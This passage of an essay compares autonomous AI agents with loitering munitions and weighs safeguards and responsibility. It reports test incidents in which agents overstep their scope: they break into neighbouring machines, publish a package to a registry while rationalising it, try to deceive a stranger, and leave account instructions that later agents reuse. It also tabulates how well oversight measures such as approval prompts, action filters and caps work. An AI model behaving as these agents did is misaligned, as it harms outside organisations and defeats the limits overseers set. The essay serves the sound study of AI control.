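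A munition's seeker may misclassify a target, but its emitter library stays the same however long the search lasts, whereas an agent can reinterpret its target category as it works. In tests that Anthropic built to provoke such reasoning, one justification was that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". The error rate q in the search formula can therefore rise with the difficulty of the task and the time already spent, rather than staying fixed for a given agent.

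An agent that earns credit only for finding the flag has much the same incentive as a munition following Kish and colleagues' "go for broke" plan, which accepts any object as a target in its last moments. Anthropic suspects that its models learned to overstep partly from flawed training tasks that rewarded shortcuts, though it has not found a single cause.

An agent can also invent a method that nobody considered when writing the instructions. People who launch a Harpy don't know which radar it will hit, but they know it will dive and explode. The British testers asked for a technical puzzle to be solved, and the agent tried to deceive a stranger. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term fits a system that pursues a request by means the requester would have refused.

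Agents can also pass on their mistakes. In the British test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Munitions with the same classifier make the same error because people built them alike, but these agents also picked up one another's plans during the search.

### Which limits help?

The limits that people have proposed for weapons mostly have counterparts for agents, and some are much easier to test.

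| Limit | Evidence that it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what the agent may touch | In 76 paired tasks by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped in 0–4% of runs with the statement and 16–21% without it | The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a more varied set |
| Repeating the limits during the task | Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of Anthropic's replays when the reminder was the latest message | It stopped in 40% when the reminder was three turns old |
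| Asking before continuing | The agent that did so overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, the others in 5.4–27.7% | The products differ in other ways too |
| Blocking risky actions automatically | Anthropic's filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's | It would have denied only 7% of the research model's |
| Offering a way to quit | The research model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target | It quit in 40% within ten turns when it was already debating whether the internet was real |

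Some of the best evidence is for having agents ask before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside one product and in 1.1% inside the product that asks. The product that asks also completed slightly more of its tasks, although Qu and colleagues excluded its runs that timed out, which may have inflated its completion rate. The result doesn't show that people will review every request carefully, and an employee who approves 46 closures in a minute adds as little oversight as an officer who approves every proposed target.

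Approval is most useful just before an irreversible step. For example, an agent could disable accounts by itself but need permission to delete them. Rules that cover whole categories of action are less precise. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which go beyond the day's goals. Spending money, sending messages and deleting things each include both necessary and excessive actions, so a rule that allows or forbids all spending would either permit excessive purchases or block necessary ones.

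Nobody seems to have tested a cap on actions in these incidents. The research model began breaking into its neighbours' machines at about action 770, Mythos 5 published its package at about action 1,400, and Opus 4.7 found the real company at about action 1,800. Judging from the records, a cap of 700 would have ended all three runs before these events, though Mythos 5 would still have spent hundreds of actions approaching outside services. But 700 is a number chosen with hindsight, and a cap would also cut off long searches that were going well.

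In the account example, limiting the agent to 20 closures a day would reduce the first day's mistakes to about four. The other six would follow unless somebody used the delay to look for complaints. A cap on the number of strikes works the same way for a salvo.

A written list of permitted systems is a weaker safeguard than a network that blocks everything else. Caldwell and colleagues found no consistent difference between a casual request and a formal document with rules of engagement. They recommend technical barriers and monitoring instead of relying on the wording. Barriers can fail too, as they did at OpenAI, so the instructions should still state the limits. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope.

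### Who answers for an agent's wrong choice?

If the agent closes the finance office's account, at least three parties will have contributed. The developer trained the agent, the deployer connected it to the company's systems, and the user gave the instruction. In a small firm, the user and the deployer may be the same person.

The user chose the vague word "unused" and may have known about the yearly tax return. But expecting the user to list everything the agent must not do would be unreasonable, since a capable assistant is supposed to spare people that work. The deployer has a stronger duty in most cases, because it decides whether the agent can delete accounts, how many it can close and who must approve. These precautions take little effort and don't require knowing how the model works.

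The developer knows things that neither of them can easily find out, such as how often the model oversteps and what its training rewarded. If a company sells an agent as able to work alone, knowing that it tends to guess instead of asking, the company should bear much of the blame for a wrong guess. If the company discloses this weakness and the deployer ignores the warning, the deployer should bear more of the blame.

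In the security tests, Anthropic trained the models and wrote the prompts, and Irregular built the environment. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to making repairs but does not admit legal liability. Meta instead pointed to Irregular's misconfiguration. Irregular did leave the connection open, but it didn't train Muse Spark to exploit what it found.

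The argument for a responsibility gap looks weak here, because people could have controlled the risk without predicting each act. AISI wrote that it had not previously been clear that testers needed to tell such models not to attack outsiders. The argument became weaker still after the disclosures, because testers who leave out that instruction can no longer say the need for it was unclear.

Victims may still have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible, because they may not know anything happened. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic discovered the intrusions by searching its own records, which it began doing only after OpenAI's disclosure.
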